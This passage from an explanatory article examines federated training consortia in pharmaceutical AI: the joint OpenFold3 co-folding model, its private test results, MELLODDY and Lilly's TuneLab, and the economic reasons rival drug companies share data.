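Shen and colleagues note that distances do not generally combine in this way. For the family of measures they study, the formula gives an upper limit, and the true distance can be much smaller, most of all when the data are complementary. Suppose the target is half urban and half rural driving, and distance means the share of cases that would have to change for two distributions to match. The urban company's data and the rural company's data are each 0.5 from the target, so the formula gives 0.5 for an equal mixture of the two, but the true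 distance is zero because the mixture matches the target.

As with FEROMA's client profiles, adding the most similar partner first therefore suits a firm that has its own target, but not firms that share one. A firm with a shared target needs a sample of it, so that it can compare the target with the combined data rather than with its own data.

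## Company consortia: rivals that trained a model together

Drug companies fit the overtaking argument better than hospitals do, because they compete and keep their most useful data secret. In the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda trained one model on data from all five companies without exchanging the data. The initiative was the first project of the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, a group of nine drug companies. Nearly all the figures on the project come from Apheris, a Berlin company that runs the network and sells the software behind it.

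### Predicting how a drug fits a protein

Almost all modern drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. A small molecule that does this is called a *ligand*. A *co-folding model* takes the chemical make-up of a protein and a ligand and predicts the three-dimensional shape they form together. Chemists can then see where the ligand sits and which changes to it might make it bind more tightly.

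OpenFold3 is a co-folding model that Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University built as an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Such models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have determined many more and kept them private. John Karanicolas of AbbVie, quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, said the archive lacks "exactly the data that's present in our internal data".

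Models can be much less accurate on companies' private structures than on public ones. On PoseBusters, a public test, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of ligands close to their true position, and Boltz-2's developers report similar results for their model, which is also public. On the companies' private structures, Boltz-2 placed 36.5% of ligands that close.

### How the five companies trained the model

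AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded the initiative, and the other three joined in October 2025, as Apheris announced in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). Each company had several thousand structures, an average of about 4,000, for a total of 20,167.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the training, though possibly for an earlier run than the one behind the final figures. The method is a form of FedAvg in which each company trains for only ten steps per round, using 16 graphics processors inside its own computer systems. Each step combines the gradients from eight batches of examples. Each company then sends back an update of about two gigabytes, and the server averages the updates once all five have arrived.

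The model was too large to average after every batch, but ten steps between averages leave little time for client drift. In preparatory tests on OpenFold3 and Boltz-1, Apheris found that federated training could match training on centralised data with the right settings.

In each round, the companies waited for the slowest one to finish, so a company that took 24 seconds longer than the others would add 40 minutes over 100 rounds. Apheris accepted the delay so that all the companies would contribute equally and none would pull the model towards its own data by training faster. This approach may also change how the companies' updates are weighted. Under FedAvg's usual weighting, a company with 6,000 structures would have three times the influence of one with 2,000. If the server instead gave equal weight to five updates of ten steps each, the two companies would have about the same influence.

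The companies also had to make their data compatible, because they had recorded structures in different formats and with different naming rules. They agreed on a common format, quality thresholds and which structures to include, and each company then checked its own data. This work removes some of the conflicts that could otherwise cause concept shift, such as two laboratories describing the same molecule in different ways.

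### Results on the pooled test set

The companies set aside 1,056 private structures for testing. The researchers counted how many predictions passed each of two tests.

The first, *PL-lDDT*, measures how closely the distances between nearby atoms where the protein and ligand meet match those in the experimental structure. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a prediction passes at 0.8 or above.

The second, *bisyRMSD*, measures how far the ligand's atoms are from their true positions when the predicted binding site is laid over the real one. It is the square root of the average squared distance. A prediction passes if the result is at most 2 ångströms, a little more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Squaring makes large errors count for more. If half of a ligand's atoms are off by 1 ångström and the other half by 3, the average error is 2, but the result is about 2.2 and the prediction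 fails. Apheris describes a public benchmark, Runs N' Poses, that uses nearly the same two thresholds.

Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after the joint training. The Boltz-2 scores come from *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易).

| Model | Good interface (PL-lDDT) | Correct ligand position (bisyRMSD) |
|---|---|---|
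| OpenFold3 before joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Joint model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Joint training produced about 174 more good interfaces and 189 more correct ligand positions among the 1,056 structures. Chance cannot explain differences this large, since the margin of error on each score is about three percentage points. The joint model still misplaces more than half of the ligands.

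A control model trained from the same starting point, but only on public structures up to November 2025, did clearly worse than the joint model, so newer public data do not explain the improvement either. The private structures also helped with a task that the training did not target. On 443 test structures with several protein chains, the joint model predicted the interface between proteins well in 62.6% of cases, compared with about 40% for a public model.

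网易 points out that the researchers had not yet tested the joint model on public benchmarks or against the newest competing models. Its lead of 10 to 11 percentage points was measured against the public models in this comparison, on the kind of data it was trained on.

### The joint model against single-company models

Each company could also have fine-tuned OpenFold3 on its own structures and shared nothing. Comparing the joint model with models trained this way helps show whether a firm that collaborates can overtake one that trains alone. Apheris reports that the joint model did better than every model fine-tuned on one company's data, but does not give the margin in its summary.

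The test set pools structures from all five companies, so it is a shared target. A company that contributed its updates but kept using the model it had fine-tuned alone would have fallen behind all four of its partners on this test, even if its own model had been the best of the five at the start. Werner and colleagues predict this outcome for a leader that shares and gets nothing back.

A single-company model could hardly have won this test, however. Suppose each company supplied a fifth of the test structures, and one company's model placed every ligand correctly in its own fifth. If it did no better than the original OpenFold3 on the rest, its score would be

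0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 28.9% = 43.1%,

which is still below the joint model's 46.8%. The same calculation for the interface gives 48.5%, against 52.1%. A company could therefore have had a perfect model for its own projects and still have lost.

Real single-company models probably fell far short of perfection on their own companies' structures. They probably also improved somewhat on the other companies' structures, because different companies often work on related proteins. But the pooled scores are not enough to determine whether any company would have done better alone on its own projects. That would require the scores of all six fine-tuned models on each company's structures. With about 211 structures per company, the margin of error on each score would be nearly seven percentage points, so only fairly large differences would be detectable.

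According to 网易, each company chose test structures from projects that were unlikely to appear in the others' training data. This prevents the joint model from scoring well merely because a partner had already trained on the same structure. It also makes the four fifths of the test that came from other companies as unfamiliar as possible to a single-company model, which probably widens the joint model's lead on the pooled set. On a company's own fifth, the choice should shrink that lead, because the partners have little data on those projects and can help the joint model only by improving its general grasp of how ligands bind.

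The joint model learned from about five times as many private structures as the average single-company model. As in the COVID-19 study, part of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than from filling gaps in each company's data. A company with 20,000 structures of its own might have done nearly as well.

The isolated models also seem to have started from OpenFold3, which was not the best public model. Boltz-2 scores 5.3 points higher on interfaces and 7.6 points higher on ligand positions without any private data. Gabriele Corso, who runs the company behind Boltz, said that fine-tuning on drug companies' private data had clearly improved Boltz too. A company working alone could fine-tune Boltz-2 on its own data, and the reported comparison does not show how far behind the consortium it would be.

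### What a company needs for its own projects

Each drug company needs its co-folding model to make good predictions for the proteins it is working on, and no customers test all the companies' models on the same set of structures. Each company is therefore closer to being judged on data like its own, although its next project may involve a protein it has never studied.

A small amount of local data can substantially improve a model for a single project. In *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets*, Apheris describes fine-tuning OpenFold3 on ten structures of one human enzyme, phosphodiesterase 10. The original model placed the ligand badly. After twenty hours of training on one processor, costing less than $100, the model placed it correctly and also improved on 17 structures it had not been trained on. This is one favourable example chosen by a company that sells the service, but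 it suggests that a firm with data on the right protein may not need a partner.

Apheris recommends that companies use a broad model for early research across many proteins and a specialised one for the later stages of a project. Members of the network can also fine-tune the joint model on their own data. A company deciding whether to join should therefore compare two specialised models, one built from the public weights and one from the joint weights. The difference between them may be much smaller than the gap on the pooled test, especially for proteins for which the company already has many structures.

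### MELLODDY: small gains on each company's own data

MELLODDY, an earlier consortium, did measure the benefit on each company's own data. It ran from 2019 to 2022 with ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK. They trained a fairly simple neural network to predict the biological activity of small molecules, such as whether a compound blocks a certain protein. The training data covered more than 21 million compounds and 2.6 billion measurements from 40,000 assays (standardised laboratory tests). The network was *multi-task*, with shared layers and a separate output for each assay. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes the platform, which combined the gradients from all the partners.

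All ten companies gained, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, but not by much. For yes-or-no predictions, the improvement was 4%, and for predictions of a quantity, it was 2%. These percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score. The companies' isolated models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the first kind of task, where 1 is perfect. A model at 0.7 would therefore have risen to

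0.7 + 0.04 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.712.

On the second kind of task, a model that explained 35% of the variation in the measurements would have gone up to about 36%.

The OpenFold3 result looks far more impressive by the same formula, since the joint model closed about a quarter of the distance between the original OpenFold3 and a perfect score on both tests. But MELLODDY's baseline was a model that each company had trained on its own data, while OpenFold3's was a public model trained without any private data, and the OpenFold3 tests used structures from all five companies. Progress in methods since MELLODDY ended in 2022 probably also explains some of the contrast. 网易 attributes it mainly to a better base model, more mature engineering and improved algorithms. Without the single-company scores, it is impossible to tell how much is due to the choice of baseline and test data.

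MELLODDY's benefit was larger for unfamiliar compounds. The researchers used *conformal prediction*, a method that lets a model give a definite answer only when it can keep its error rate below a chosen limit. The share of compounds with a definite answer rose by a median of 12% across the partners. This suggests that the companies learned something about chemistry outside their own collections, where a partner should help according to the overtaking argument. The evidence is indirect because the measure counts definite answers, whether or not they are correct, and the error rate is reliably below the limit only if the new compounds resemble those used to calibrate the method.

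Companies that contributed little data gained more than those that contributed a lot. Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." The largest hospital in the COVID-19 study likewise gained the least. The taxi example predicts the same for firms with their own targets, because a firm with a lot of data has little sampling error left to remove.

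A small contributor may gain more than a large one and still have the worse model, if it started far enough behind. MELLODDY's results cannot be used to rank the companies, because each company tested its models on its own assays and the scores are not comparable.

The companies' data may also have overlapped too much for anyone to gain much. Ola Engkvist, a computational chemist at AstraZeneca who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that the bottleneck is a lack of diversity in the data. Most drug research concentrates on molecules relevant to known diseases, and companies seldom record failed experiments in a usable form. If all ten collections have the same gaps, combining them mostly adds data in areas they already cover.

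### TuneLab: a large company opens its models to small ones

TuneLab, which Eli Lilly launched in September 2025, is closer to a strong firm helping weaker ones. Lilly offers small biotechnology companies free use of 18 models, trained on data that it values at $1 billion. The models predict properties such as a compound's toxicity, how the body absorbs and breaks it down, and how easy it would be to manufacture.

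In return, the small companies let Lilly train the models on their data through federated learning. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, told Amsen that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project". If a small company's compounds differ from Lilly's, they may be more useful to Lilly than the same number of extra compounds from its own laboratories.

Lilly also decides who takes part. More than 600 companies applied at the launch, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50, after interviews about their scientific rigour and needs. Amsen presents this vetting as a way to avoid the unequal participation seen in MELLODDY.

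Under these terms, unlike the arrangement that Werner and colleagues warn about, the stronger firm receives updates from every partner, so its model improves as well. A small company could still make better predictions than Lilly for the small company's own compounds by combining Lilly's models with private data that it has not contributed. The published terms of the exchange can't show whether this happens. Testing it would require comparing both firms' models on the small company's compounds and on a broad set.

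### Who receives the model, and why rivals agreed

All five companies in the OpenFold3 project received the same joint model, so none overtook another by collaborating. But the company that had the best model when training alone lost its lead, at least until the partners began to fine-tune the joint model separately.

Companies outside the project may have lost more. According to Apheris, the weights belong to the members that took part. Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim belonged to the network in 2025 but were not among the five companies that trained the model, so under these rules they would not receive it. Amsen writes that the project will improve the public version of OpenFold3 for everyone, but the ownership terms make it unlikely that the joint weights will become part of that version. According to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress, the consortium had no plans in 2025 to release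 its model beyond its members.

A model that only members can use gives companies a reason to join, because a company that stays out faces several rivals with a better tool. Sharing the model also limits how much each member can gain over the others. This arrangement resembles the exchange in Tang and colleagues' market model where two firms share everything with each other and leave out a third.

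It is less clear whether the five companies contributed equal amounts of data. Each provided the same computing power and "several thousand" structures, which could mean 3,000 from one company and 7,000 from another. In one of Tsoy and Konstantinov's market models, a firm that sells the same product as its partner agrees to a full exchange only if the partner has at least 71% as much data. The five companies may have met that condition, but the published description is not precise enough to confirm it.

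In the duopoly model of Werner and colleagues, full sharing drives both firms' revenue to zero. These companies shared fully anyway, most likely because they sell patented drugs rather than predictions. Two companies can use identical co-folding models and still develop different medicines. A better model also affects only a small part of drug development. Aled Edwards, who leads the Structural Genomics Consortium, a public research partnership, told Amsen that a medicine takes 10 to 20 years to develop after researchers discover its target, and that AI might shorten the first year to six months. A company that helps a rival save six months risks much less than a carmaker that gives its competitor a safer self-driving system.

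The companies also had to believe that the joint model would not reveal their compounds. The researchers tried to reconstruct training structures from the model and to work out which structures it had been trained on, and found no leak that an attacker could exploit. To confirm that a compound was in the training data, an attacker would already need its full experimental structure, and so would learn little from the attack.

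### Consortia as a selected sample

The average gain in successful consortia is likely to be higher than the gain from pairing companies at random, because their members are a selected group. The companies in the OpenFold3 project chose to join, passed security reviews and could prepare their data to a common standard. Lilly had rejected or not yet admitted more than nine in ten TuneLab applicants. A company whose data conflicted with the others' would probably have dropped out before anyone could measure the harm.

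Because firms choose whether to join a consortium, the results can also miss the cases in which collaboration would have helped most. A market leader whose data would fill a large gap for its rivals has the strongest reason to refuse, so the consortia that form may under-represent pairs of firms in which the weaker one would overtake the stronger.

Outside funding can affect which companies take part. The European Union's Innovative Medicines Initiative helped to fund MELLODDY, so a company could join as an experiment without expecting better predictions to repay the cost. The OpenFold3 project offers slightly better evidence that members find the results useful, because three of them, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, went on to found a second project, AISB Bind, with AstraZeneca, a MELLODDY partner. AISB Bind will train a model to predict how strongly a small molecule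 binds to a protein, using structures, measurements of binding strength and results from large screening experiments. Two other OpenFold3 members, Astex and Takeda, are not among the founders, which could have many explanations, including disappointment or different research priorities.

Some companies are looking for the missing data elsewhere. AstraZeneca is also part of Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium that produces and publishes new data. Engkvist suggested to Amsen that this might be better than more complex federated learning. OpenBind, a British project, aims to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with ligands within five years, about 25 times as many as the five companies used. It released its first data in August 2026. If those structures cover the kinds of compound that companies now keep private, a firm that trains alone could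 fill many of its gaps without helping or depending on a rival.
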